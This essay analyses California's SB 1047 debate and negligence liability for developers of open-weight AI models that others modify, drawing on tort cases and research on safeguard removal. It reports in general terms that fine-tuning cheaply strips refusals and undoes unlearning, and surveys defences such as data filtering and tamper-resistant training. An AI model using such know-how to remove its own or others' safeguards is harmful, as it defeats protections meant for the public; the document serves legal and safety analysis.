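Supporters preferred comparisons with regulated products. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied to Li on August 15 in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an op-ed that Wiener's office had helped to place. He noted that companies may not simply vouch for the safety of their own medicines or aircraft, and Marcus made the same comparison. A critic can fairly answer that a medicine is much easier to test than a model because it has few intended uses. SB 1047 partly addressed this difficulty by covering only a few catastrophic uses, though testing for those would still have been hard.

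The argument is strongest when whoever deploys the model is identifiable and wants to obey the law. In the hospital case, a rule requiring the university to test its diagnostic system would address the mistake, and the university knows far more about its patients than the original developer. Ng suggested outlawing nonconsensual deepfake pornography, which would address the image case directly, at least when the police can find the culprit.

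The argument for regulating deployment rather than release is much weaker when the person deploying the system is an attacker who has stripped its safeguards. As a16z pointed out, federal law already prohibits bioweapons and large cyberattacks. A requirement to test a system before deploying it will not deter someone willing to break those laws, and Howard himself accepts that regulation can define what is illegal without controlling what people do. A power company can still improve its security, and a laboratory supplier can check its orders. But only the original developer can make the model less useful to the attacker before the attacker obtains it, and a law that doesn't cover release would not require the developer to do so.

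Howard also found a drafting problem. The June 5 text defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a system that works out how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. He doubted that this covered a model trained only to predict missing words, and warned that a broader definition would block all open release of the largest models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a hearing the day after his essay appeared, used the June 5 wording to define "artificial intelligence" instead. Howard later added a note that the committee had told him the original definition was meant for systems. The amendment made the loophole he had described harder to argue for, but it kept the duties on released models, which he most wanted to change.

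Li also complained that the bill ignored harms AI applications were already causing, such as bias and deepfakes. Sunny Gandhi, whose youth organization Encode Justice co-sponsored the bill, agreed in *Setting the Record Straight* that it did not address deepfakes, but thought California needed separate laws for those problems. That answer is sufficient, because a law about catastrophic harm does not prevent the legislature from passing another about deepfakes.

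### Nobody can keep track of an open model

Ben Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, wrote on August 23, a day after the last amended text. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes an open-weight image generator. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview from September, after both houses had passed the bill, the law professor Mark Lemley raised much the same objection. Together with Li's complaint about shutdown, it comes to this:

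1. The bill requires an original developer to prevent dangerous modifications, to trace what copies of its model do, and to be able to shut the model down.
2. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things.
3. So no developer that publishes its weights can comply.
4. So the bill bans the open release of the largest models in all but name.

Hardly anyone disputed the second premise. Brooks reported more than eight million downloads of Meta's Llama 3 in a single month, and compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Lemley called it "essentially impossible" to track changes to open code or ensure that an off switch would work. The argument therefore depends on whether the bill required developers to do these things.

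Whether the shutdown rule covered modified models depends on the date of the text. The June 20 text limited the rule to derivatives that the developer controlled, but also applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener wrote on July 1 that the amendment made clear that the rule stopped applying once a model left the developer's possession. A month later, a16z replied that the text did not support this. Four days after that, Li wrote that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. Marcus told her that the rule did not apply to copies outside the developer's control.

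Brookings thinks the wording could have caused confusion, and it probably did. Downloaded copies seemed to be exempt because unmodified copies counted as derivatives, yet the phrase "a covered model" seemed to cover them again. The August amendments added the missing limit. Li's reading of the text in front of her was therefore possible, although the bill's author and the Assembly committee had both rejected it. Lemley was repeating an objection that the legislature had already addressed, and he acknowledged that the authors had made changes to help open source.

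Li's related fear that the programs people built on might be deleted also had some basis in the earlier drafts. According to the committee's June summary, a court could order a violator to delete a model and its weights. The enrolled text no longer named that remedy, though courts could still have issued injunctions. Neither version gave developers a way to delete copies from other people's computers.

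Brooks knew that the shutdown rule had changed and concentrated on the other duties. He quoted the requirement for "administrative, technical, and physical" protections against misuse and modification. The full clause asked for reasonable cybersecurity protections for "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". The words "controlled by the developer" may apply only to the derivatives and not to the model itself, an ambiguity that the legislature had just removed from the shutdown rule. The better reading is that downloaded copies were exempt, since even an unmodified copy was a derivative, but the drafting was flawed, as Brooks's objection showed. His objection to the tracing duty was weaker, because he left out the words that limited it to reasonable care and to what was reasonably possible.

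He also wrote that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse a model to cause $500 million in losses, even after sophisticated attackers had spent $10 million modifying it. The bill required no such guarantee, but it did leave the original developer with the duties when a modifier spent less than $10 million. Supporters answered this part of the objection least well. Gandhi replied that a fine-tuner who spent more than that would take over responsibility for safety. Brookings reports that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, which is less than one four-millionth of the threshold.

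Supporters acknowledged that some open releases might not remain lawful. Brookings concedes that the bill made open release harder to the extent that a jury would think it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. Bengio said that compliance would not be trivial for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, and that banning illegal activity in the terms of service would not be enough. He cited an open image model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material in violation of the developer's terms, and that nobody could recall.

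A developer could therefore have complied with the bill and still published a model, as long as its risks remained reasonable after foreseeable tampering. Brooks and Lemley were right that nothing done after release could make a more dangerous model safe. That is a reason to examine the model more carefully beforehand, but it does not show that compliance was impossible.

### Frightened developers will stop publishing weights

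The last objection does not require the bill to ban anything:

1. Vague standards and large penalties leave developers unsure which releases are lawful.
2. Unsure developers will keep their weights private, even when release would be safe.
3. Academics cannot afford to train the largest models and depend on weights that companies publish.
4. So research and teaching will suffer, although the bill places no duties on universities.

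Li made this argument on August 6, asking how universities could train computer science students without access to suitable models. The same week, CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby and an opponent of the bill, publicized a statement by researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. The researchers also expected fewer open releases, which they said would harm research. Howard argued that safety research would also suffer, because outsiders need the weights to study how a model works.

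Marcus and Bengio replied that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million. The typical academic therefore had nothing to fear from the attorney general, but the objection was about what academics receive from companies that the bill did cover. A better reply is that the bill would have affected only future models. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, acknowledges that the bill would not have banned any existing open model, though it says the bill would gradually phase out open models near the frontier. The letter uses the name the bill had before mid-April, so it probably addresses an early version. Students could have kept studying the models they already had, but researchers who needed the newest and most capable ones had more reason to worry.

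The concern persisted after the August amendments. On August 30, Mozilla (2024) still warned of serious harm to open source. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, said before the governor's decision that its objections from May remained.

SB 1047 never took effect, so it is hard to establish how often it would have led developers to withhold model weights. The critics' evidence in 2024 consisted largely of predictions. The veto petition had 228 entries, including those of the well-known researchers Yann LeCun and Ion Stoica, although at least four people appeared twice. One signatory, a scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA, wrote that the bill would make publishing weights far too risky for large organizations. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, said that it would kill the open development on which safety research depends. These are informed opinions, but the petition's signatories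 are not a representative sample of developers, and neither comment identified a model that a company had decided to withhold.

The founder of Nous Research, an AI company that works with open models, wrote in the petition that the company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California because of the bill. This is evidence of alarm, but not that the company would withhold a model. Moving might not have exempted the company from the bill either. Wiener maintained that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, though a16z replied that the text contained no such condition.

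The other report comes from a16z, which noted in its August letter that Meta had recently decided not to release in the European Union a Llama model that handled images as well as text, citing the EU's regulations. The decision shows that a major open-weight developer will forgo a large market when it dislikes the rules. But a16z does not connect the decision to liability for modified copies, and withholding a model from one region is a smaller step than keeping its weights private everywhere.

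In 2025, Decoded's newsletter item *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that SB 813, a bill for voluntary AI testing, had won support from opponents of SB 1047. The scholars' letter behind the report, *Open Letter: The Merits of SB 813*, came from Fathom, a nonprofit co-sponsoring the bill, so it was not a neutral survey. Still, it suggests that some of the opposition in 2024 was to compulsory duties and penalties rather than to safety testing itself. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed another California AI bill, SB 53, in a 2025 California State Senate press release, but he had also favored SB 1047, so his support does not show that any critic had changed sides.

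Companies have also continued to publish weights under ordinary negligence law. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b after the veto, when an injured person could already have tried to sue it for carelessness. If Brookings is right that SB 1047 mostly clarified that law, the release is modest evidence against the prediction that few or no developers would have dared to publish under the bill. The evidence is only modest because the bill would have added audits, penalties and an attorney general with the resources to bring a case.

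The fear of a chilling effect is therefore reasonable for models near the frontier, but little evidence supports the more sweeping forecasts, such as the end of academic AI. Even a reliable count of withheld models would not show how much the bill had harmed research, because the bill is intended to keep some models private, such as one that tests show could be turned into a competent assistant for bioterrorists with $2.50 of fine-tuning. Researchers should be concerned about safe models that companies withhold because they cannot predict what a jury would think. Measuring that loss would require knowing why each company withheld its model.

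## Foreseeability: when a predictable modification counts against the original developer

A jury deciding whether a developer took reasonable care would have to consider what the developer could have expected others to do with its model. In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognized a real chance of it. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot escape liability merely because the danger never occurred to it. It also applies as of the time of release, so later discoveries do not count against the developer.

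Judges developed the idea of foreseeability case by case. In the draft law article *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane explains that it requires people to consider the likely consequences of their actions, including how others will react.

A developer can foresee a kind of modification without foreseeing any particular one. For example, the developer may be nearly certain that someone will remove a model's refusals without knowing who will do it or why. Negligence law generally requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Ramakrishnan cites a Florida case, *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the court recognized a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal use, even if its holder did not know who might steal it.

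Someone harmed by a modified model can therefore argue that the original developer should have planned for the modification, because people predictably strip the safeguards from open-weight models and a careful developer plans for what other people will predictably do. On this argument, a developer that released its model without such a plan was careless and should answer for the harm that followed. The evidence that people strip safeguards is strong, but it is harder to say how much planning the law should expect and whether a failure to plan is enough for liability.

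### How predictable the removal of safeguards is

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They give no exact count, and the figure does not show how many people use these models or what for. Some users have harmless reasons. For example, Dolphin, the derivative of Qwen 2 that Jeremy Howard described, gave franker answers about Xinjiang than the original.

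Protections designed to survive modification have not worked well either. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge so that a modifier cannot easily bring it back. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid the unlearning, whereas the first round of training uses trillions of words and word fragments.

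A developer that publishes a popular model's weights today can't plausibly say that it did not expect anyone to remove the safeguards. But removing them does not by itself injure anyone, and negligence law is concerned with the risk of injury. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how that risk bears on care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. On his account, a person who skips a precaution is careless if

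B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Courts seldom do the arithmetic, but the formula helps to show what predictability contributes.

For a stripped model to cause harm, somebody must first remove the safeguards, which is almost certain to happen to a popular open-weight model. Somebody must then use a stripped copy to cause a serious harm they could not otherwise have caused. If the chance of such misuse is 1 in 1,000 and the loss would be $500 million, the expected loss is $500,000, and a precaution that halves the risk is worth $250,000. A developer would be careless to refuse to spend $100,000 on that precaution, but not to refuse to spend $5 million. If the chance of misuse were 1 in 20, the precaution would be worth $12.5 million, and refusing to spend $5 million on it would also be careless.

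These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They illustrate why a developer's liability should depend mainly on what it could have learned about the harm its model might do without safeguards, even when someone is almost certain to remove them.

Some developers' own statements would count against them. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. Ramakrishnan notes that AI companies promised the White House in 2023 to test for misuse, including ways their systems might make weapons easier to develop. A company that has said such things would struggle to persuade a jury that it could not foresee the misuse of a similar model whose safeguards had been removed. But Williams and colleagues found few verified cases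 of concrete harm from modified models, so a developer could argue that serious misuse looked unlikely when it released the weights.

### Robinson, Liriano and the missing guards

Courts have not yet settled how this reasoning applies to AI models, but they have decided many cases about machines whose owners removed the safety guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and the machine caught a worker's hand. New York's highest court dismissed the worker's negligence and strict liability claims against the manufacturer. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) restated the same court's rule that a manufacturer is not responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature of a safe product, "however foreseeable that modification may have been."

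The manufacturer in Robinson did more than foresee the modification; as a dissenting judge in the 2014 case pointed out, it knew exactly what its customer was doing to the gate. The court nevertheless reasoned that a manufacturer must sell a machine that is safe when it leaves the factory, but need not design one that nobody can abuse. The employer had disabled the gate to meet its own production needs and was responsible for that choice. This reasoning makes Robinson a very favorable precedent for original developers.

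The same court limited the rule 18 years later. Luis Liriano was 17 and had worked at a grocery store for a week when he lost his hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder. His employer had removed the guard. According to *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, a law review article on the case (Bowbeer and Killoran, 1999), the manufacturer, Hobart, had put no label on the grinder telling people to use it only with the guard on. Hobart began putting such labels on new grinders in 1962 and had learned before the accident that some buyers were forcing the guards off.

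In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about an alteration even when Robinson bars a claim about the design. It left the question of Hobart's liability to the federal court that had sought its opinion, and that court upheld the finding against Hobart. The federal court reasoned that a jury could find that some workers did not know that guards existed, and that telling them would have cost little. The jury had assigned only 5 percent of the responsibility to Hobart and 95 percent to the employer, and a second jury later assigned a third of the responsibility to Liriano himself.

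Foreseeability therefore counted against Hobart on the warning, but it could not have on the design. Hand's formula may explain the difference, since a label costs very little and a guard that nobody can remove may be impossible to make. Bowbeer and Killoran, one of whom was a lawyer at 3M, thought the result absurd, arguing that the danger of a meat grinder is obvious and that Liriano could not read English. They have a point about Liriano, but a label might still have influenced his employer or a coworker.

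The 2014 case limited Robinson in a way that matters more for AI. A farmer had removed a broken plastic shield from a post-hole digger and never replaced it. The machine later caught a 16-year-old girl's jacket and severed her arm. The defendants relied on Robinson and lost, and the girl kept a verdict of about $8.8 million. The shield had broken after repeatedly hitting the ground. One of the engineers admitted that the shield sometimes hit the ground in field trials, yet nobody had tested whether it could withstand this. Abdus-Salaam held that Robinson protects the maker of a safe product, and that a jury could find this product unsafe from the start because its safety feature was badly designed.

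Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals resembles the employer in Robinson, while a careless modifier, who may wear away the safety training without noticing, is more like the farmer. A developer that encourages people to fine-tune its model but never checks whether the safeguards survive has made much the same mistake as the engineers who never tested their shield against the ground. New York also makes an exception for products that a manufacturer purposely builds to work without a safety feature. That exception might cover a model released with a separate filter that any user can leave off.

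There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on these cases. First, they come from product liability, which may not apply to models, although the court in Robinson also rejected the negligence claim. Second, they come from New York, which was unusually generous to manufacturers. Wilensky, Schaerf and Kelly (2014), in *Foreseeability and the Erosion of the Material Alteration Defense*, described the state's rule as fairly absolute, unlike the rule in many other states, until the 2014 decision brought it closer to theirs. Third, an altered grinder endangers the people in one shop, whereas an altered model can spread to thousands of computers and injure people who have never seen it. That makes L larger and weakens the case for leaving responsibility entirely to the modifier.

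A duty to warn would also be less useful for AI than it was for meat grinders. A warning would help a university that does not realize that fine-tuning may damage a model's safeguards, but it would not stop a person who strips the safeguards on purpose, since that person already knows they are gone. Someone harmed by a deliberately stripped model would need a claim about the decision to release the model, which is close to the kind of claim that the court rejected in Robinson. SB 1047 would have departed from Robinson by requiring developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that even altered copies did not cause a catastrophe.

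### Too many possible modifications

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability for modification would be much too broad, and his reasons also count against treating foreseeability as sufficient for liability. The developer of a model that only drives cars has to think about driving, while the developer of a general-purpose model would have to think about medicine, programming, finance and everything else people might adapt it for, and how each adaptation might go wrong. This makes harmful changes to a general-purpose model much harder to anticipate, and harder to insure against.

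Ramakrishnan gives two examples of misuse. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a model makes sending e-mail so easy that a criminal can infect many more computers with malware. Anyone could have imagined these crimes in advance, but he finds it implausible that the developer should pay for them simply because its model made them possible.

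American courts have treated older products in a similar way. According to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that Ramakrishnan quotes, it is "somewhat foreseeable" that some car buyers will drive irresponsibly. Courts have still ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have valid licenses. A judge can make such a ruling before the case reaches a jury. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court also refused to hold the maker of a component that was not itself defective liable for dangers in other companies' products that included it. The court doubted that component makers could insure against every such hazard. An original developer could fairly compare its model to a component.

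People use "foreseeable" in a weak and a strong sense. Almost every modification is foreseeable in the weak sense that someone could have imagined it. Far fewer are foreseeable in the strong sense that a developer could have identified them beforehand and done something about them. Foreseeable modifications can therefore be both vast in number and hard to foresee. Making developers liable for everything that is foreseeable in the weak sense would amount to strict liability.

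But the removal of safeguards is foreseeable in the strong sense, because it is a single, well-known kind of change that a developer can prepare for without guessing each modifier's purpose. A model's generality does not make this harder to predict, just as the many uses of a car do not make it harder to predict that some drivers will speed. Generality is a better argument that the later harms are hard to foresee, because nobody can list everything people might do with a model without safeguards.

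Even there, the argument is weaker when the harm depends on an ability that is dangerous in itself. Ramakrishnan contrasts sending e-mail efficiently, which is generally useful, with designing new pathogens, which he thinks one could plausibly call abnormally dangerous. He opposes strict liability in both cases, partly because courts have generally refused to impose it on those who merely sell or distribute dangerous things. The contrast is still useful in a negligence case, because developers can check a model for a handful of abilities that might be used to kill large numbers of people, as several already do, even though they can't check for every possible misuse.

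Ramakrishnan does not use the argument to excuse developers altogether. He prefers negligence because it lets judges limit the duty in some kinds of case and keep it in others. He leaves open exactly where they should draw the line, which is understandable in an article about choosing between negligence and its alternatives, but original developers most need to know this.

### What a developer should have known

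If foreseeability depended on what a developer actually knew, the developer would be best off knowing as little as possible. Rane describes such a paradox, in which ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behavior by instinct, while the companies that could learn to predict it through testing have the least incentive to try. Ramakrishnan also worries that the prospect of liability may discourage developers from investigating risks or disclosing what they find.

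An objective standard reduces this problem because it covers what the developer should have known. Rane would have courts look at whether the developer ran the best available tests or was willfully blind. The article proposes that courts start from a presumption that AI behavior is less predictable than human behavior. A developer could rebut that presumption with published studies of its model's behavior, independent testing across a realistic range of uses, and data that outsiders can check. The article's two worked examples are a self-driving car and a hiring tool, so the proposal needs some adaptation to cover a stranger who changes a model. Its closest match to that case is a suggested review process for new uses of a model that has already passed its tests.

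Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) and Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), both cited by Ramakrishnan, suggest holding AI developers to a professional standard of care like the one for doctors. This would give juries something more definite than their own sense of what is reasonable. But malpractice law mostly judges doctors by what other competent doctors do. If few developers tested how their models behave after modification, those that didn't could cite that as the custom of the profession.

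For modified models, the better standard is what a competent developer would have learned by testing modifications of its own model before release. A developer that skips this testing should not be able to plead ignorance of what it would have revealed. Developers would still have some incentive not to test, because a test that reveals a danger leaves a record for the victim's lawyers to find. But if the model is open-weight, the victim's experts can run the skipped test on the published weights, even years later.

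The court would then have to avoid judging the developer with hindsight. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects. A court could hardly expect a developer to have predicted this before researchers discovered it. After they published the result, a developer that offered its model for fine-tuning had reason to check for similar effects.

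### The hospital, the power company and the virus

In the hospital case, the developer knew who was modifying the model and what they planned to do. The university's carelessness alone would still not count against the developer, which had no reason to suspect it. It would be different if the developer knew of a hidden weakness, such as a tendency to stop expressing doubt after narrow medical fine-tuning. The university might not discover this until a patient had suffered, while the developer could have mentioned it in an e-mail. Liriano's case supports holding the developer liable for failing to warn the university, provided that the missing warning led to the wrong diagnosis.

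In the stripped-safeguard case, the developer could foresee that somebody would remove the refusals, even though it had never heard of the attacker. Its responsibility depends mainly on what it knew or should have known about the model's hacking ability. The attack was foreseeable in the strong sense if a competent test would have shown that a stripped copy could shut down a power company. If such a test would have shown only modest skill, the developer has a good defense, even though the removal was predictable.

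A New York developer would still cite Robinson and argue that its model was safe until the attacker tampered with it. The dissenting judge in 2014 would probably have agreed, since he thought a machine was safe if it could not have caused the accident with its shield in place. The majority's approach would let a jury consider whether the safeguard was reasonably designed. The jury could well find that it was not if the developer knew that a trivial amount of fine-tuning would defeat the safeguard and relied on nothing else. Even then, foreseeability would not settle the case, because the court would also have to decide whether the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation and whether any precaution could have resisted removal for long.

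A developer can also foresee, at least in general terms, that someone may modify its model to add a capability. A developer that filters the literature on dangerous viruses out of its training data does so because it expects that someone may want the model to have that knowledge. This precaution should not be treated as an admission of fault, because it was a sensible response to a foreseen danger, and negligence law does not require such a step to succeed. The developer's position would be much weaker if it had released the weights after its own tests showed that a small amount of further training gave the model the missing ability.

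## Control: whether responsibility ends when the developer can no longer intervene

A developer may foresee that people will misuse modified copies of its model and still be unable to stop them. Brooks and Lemley relied on this when they argued that no open-weight developer could comply with SB 1047. The same fact can support a broader argument, that the developer should not answer for modified copies at all:

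1. People answer for a harm only if they could have prevented it.
2. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot monitor, correct or recall other people's copies.
3. So the developer cannot prevent what other people make of those copies.
4. So the developer should not answer for the harm those copies do.

The first step is plausible and the second is true, but the third holds only after publication. Before then, the developer could have prevented the harm by withholding the weights or publishing a less dangerous model. Neighbors will blame someone who lights a bonfire in a dry, windy field, even though that person can't call back the sparks.

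The main reply to the control argument is that the developer had full control over whether to publish the model and knew that publication was irrevocable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. They treat this asymmetry as a reason for more caution before release, not as an excuse afterwards. Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models.

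Ending responsibility when control ends would also reward developers for giving up control. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. One offers its model only through its own service and carelessly overlooks a customer who is fine-tuning it for an attack. The other publishes its model's weights, and a stranger fine-tunes the model for the same kind of attack. Only the first company would have to answer for the harm, although the second had left the victims with less protection.

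Publishing a model's weights is not careless merely because the developer cannot take them back. A knife maker also loses control of a kitchen knife when it is sold, and few people think selling knives is wrong for that reason. Since the developer cannot intervene later, its conduct should be judged as of the day of release. It should answer for harm done with a modified copy if it failed to take a reasonable precaution available at that time, given what it knew or should have known.

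### What a developer controls, and when

Before release, every developer controls what its model learns, how thoroughly it is tested and who gets access to it. After release, mainly the developers of closed models keep control. Even a developer that cannot reach a modified copy may be able to control the modifier, by choosing who modifies the model, giving them instructions, binding them by contract or supervising their work.

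The developer at least chose who modified its model in the hospital case, but it did not in the stripped-safeguard case, so a claim against it there must rest entirely on what it did before release.

Developers do not fully control even their closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised its safety training. If a company that sells fine-tuning carelessly fails to look for such jobs, Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law suits the resulting claim better than product liability, because the fault lies in the monitoring and not in the model's design. Giving up control therefore removes the extra duties that come with it, but not the duties that applied before release.

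### Lent cars and stolen anthrax

Courts have long applied the doctrine of negligent entrustment, under which a person who supplies something to another is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use it in a way that endangered others. The rule appears in section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the earlier edition of the summary of American law that Ramakrishnan quotes. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The lender cannot intervene once the friend drives away, but that is no defense, because the careless act was lending the car.

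The doctrine fits private transfers of model weights well. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that considers its newest model too dangerous for the public but gives a copy to an outside organization for testing. Someone there steals the model and uses it to do harm, and a proper check would have revealed the danger beforehand. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer could be liable for negligence. The doctrine is also why grounds for suspicion would matter in the hospital case.

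Negligent entrustment fits publishing a model less well than lending a car to a drunk friend, because the developer knows nothing about any particular downloader. It knows only that a few of the millions who download a popular model will probably be dangerous. Publishing the model gives it to those few, but withholding it also denies it to every researcher, hospital and small company that would have used it well. Refusing to lend a car to one drunk person doesn't stop anyone else from driving. This difference is a good reason not to treat every open release as negligent entrustment, though it is less persuasive for a model with an ability so dangerous that even a few bad users could kill large numbers of people.

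*United States v. Stevens*, the Florida anthrax case that Ramakrishnan cites, addresses the control argument more directly. In fall 2001, someone mailed anthrax to the company in Boca Raton where Robert Stevens worked, and he died after inhaling it. His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the anthrax came from one of their laboratories, that their security was poor, and that samples had been missing from an Army laboratory as early as 1992.

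In *United States of America v. Stevens* (2008), the government argued that it had no "duty or ability to control" the unknown person who had taken and mailed the anthrax. Stevens answered that she was suing because the government's own work had created a danger to the public that it then failed to contain, not because it had failed to control a criminal. Justice Anstead, writing for a 4–1 majority of the Florida Supreme Court, accepted her argument. The court held that a laboratory that handles such materials owes the general public reasonable care to keep others from taking and spreading them.

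Two parts of the court's reasoning apply to AI. The court distinguished creating a risk from failing to help someone already in danger, and people owe strangers much more care when they create the risk. Developers act when they train and publish a model, so they are not mere bystanders to a modifier's crime, contrary to the control argument. The court also held that "as the risk grows greater, so does the duty," and noted that potential victims could hardly protect themselves once anthrax was loose. On this reasoning, people who release something dangerous should take more care if they cannot recall it.

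The comparison fails in other respects. The laboratories never meant to let the anthrax out, so better security would have protected the public without depriving anyone of a benefit. An open-weight developer releases its model on purpose, for the benefit of its users. The anthrax case more closely resembles one in which a developer guards unpublished weights badly and a thief takes them, which is the situation Ramakrishnan cites it for. He believes that ordinary negligence law also applies to open release, but that a court might make an exception on policy grounds. Courts sometimes make such exceptions when a criminal caused the harm, but often do not when the defendant let someone steal a dangerous thing and the harm was severe and highly foreseeable.

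Anthrax is also deadly without any modification, whereas most models are mostly useful, and some become dangerous only after someone modifies them. The parallel is therefore closer when a model already had a latent ability to attack power grids than when a modifier had to add that ability. The Florida court decided only that Stevens could pursue her claim. She still had to prove where the anthrax came from, that security was careless and that the carelessness led to her husband's death. The dissenting judge thought even this went too far. He would have limited the duty to people the laboratory should have recognized as likely to come into contact with the material, which would exclude most victims of a modified model.

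*Stevens* is thus good authority against the claim that a developer owes no duty because it could not control the criminal. It is much weaker authority for the claim that publishing weights breaches a duty, because breach depends on what precautions the developer could have taken and how well they work.

### Precautions before release

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that leaving dangerous material out of the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped prepare their statement of research priorities.

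In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had filtered out text relevant to biological threats, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models were substantially resistant to up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens of such text. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training, according to Casper and colleagues, though it also removed many harmless documents.

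Even so, this much resistance would not make an attack expensive. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, fine-tuning a model with 400 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 7×10^20 operations. That would have cost roughly $500 at Jack Clark's 2024 price. Finding so much specialized text may be harder, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. They also note that the filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper along with the question. A modifier who adds a search tool might therefore restore part of the missing ability without any fine-tuning.

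Tamper-resistant training has a worse record. It tries to make a model's safeguards survive later changes, for instance by simulating a modifier's attacks during training and adjusting the model until the attacks fail. Researchers who propose such defenses often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack the same kinds of defenses, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. That is still better than ordinary safety training, which fails within dozens of steps, but the defenses that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The gap between the inventors' results and the outsiders' gives a court good reason to distrust a developer that tested its safeguards only against its own attacks.

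A developer can also find out how dangerous its model could become by making a dangerous version itself. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, as Eric Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. To make a copy as capable as possible in biology and hacking, they fine-tuned it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web, and on security puzzles. It did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "high" level of danger in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish gpt-oss.

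Such a test gives better evidence than an ordinary one because it measures what a competent modifier could get out of the model, rather than how the model behaves with its safeguards in place. The result is still only an estimate, because people also modify models by merging them, deleting parts of them or editing individual weights, and nobody can test every combination. In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other open-weight model near the frontier whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

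Staged release lets a developer keep control a little longer. Z.AI delayed the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, write that selected security partners examined the model first, a wider group then used it through the company's service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A delay like this can reveal misuse while the developer can still change its plans, though it does not make the published model harder to modify. Ramakrishnan points out that it can also give the operators of critical infrastructure time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. In the stripped-safeguard case, that might have saved the power company even though nobody could have stopped the modifier.

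### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. This reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company's previous model had scored 33 percent. Moonshot published the new model's weights on November 4 (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026), after first offering the model through its own service.

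The precaution had a small effect. Without it, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next, and the removal reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The remaining rise, from 33 to 81, matters more to a potential victim because it shows how much more an attacker could do with Moonshot's new weights than with its old ones.

Moonshot's method may also be less durable than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the model shares a base with its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably removed the material from this later training, and the model still has whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking in its first round. Someone modifying the model would then have to give it some practice in attacking systems, but would not have to teach it the subject from scratch. The scores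 don't show how much practice that would take. Hacking is also harder to filter out than virology, because defending computer systems requires much of the same knowledge as attacking them.

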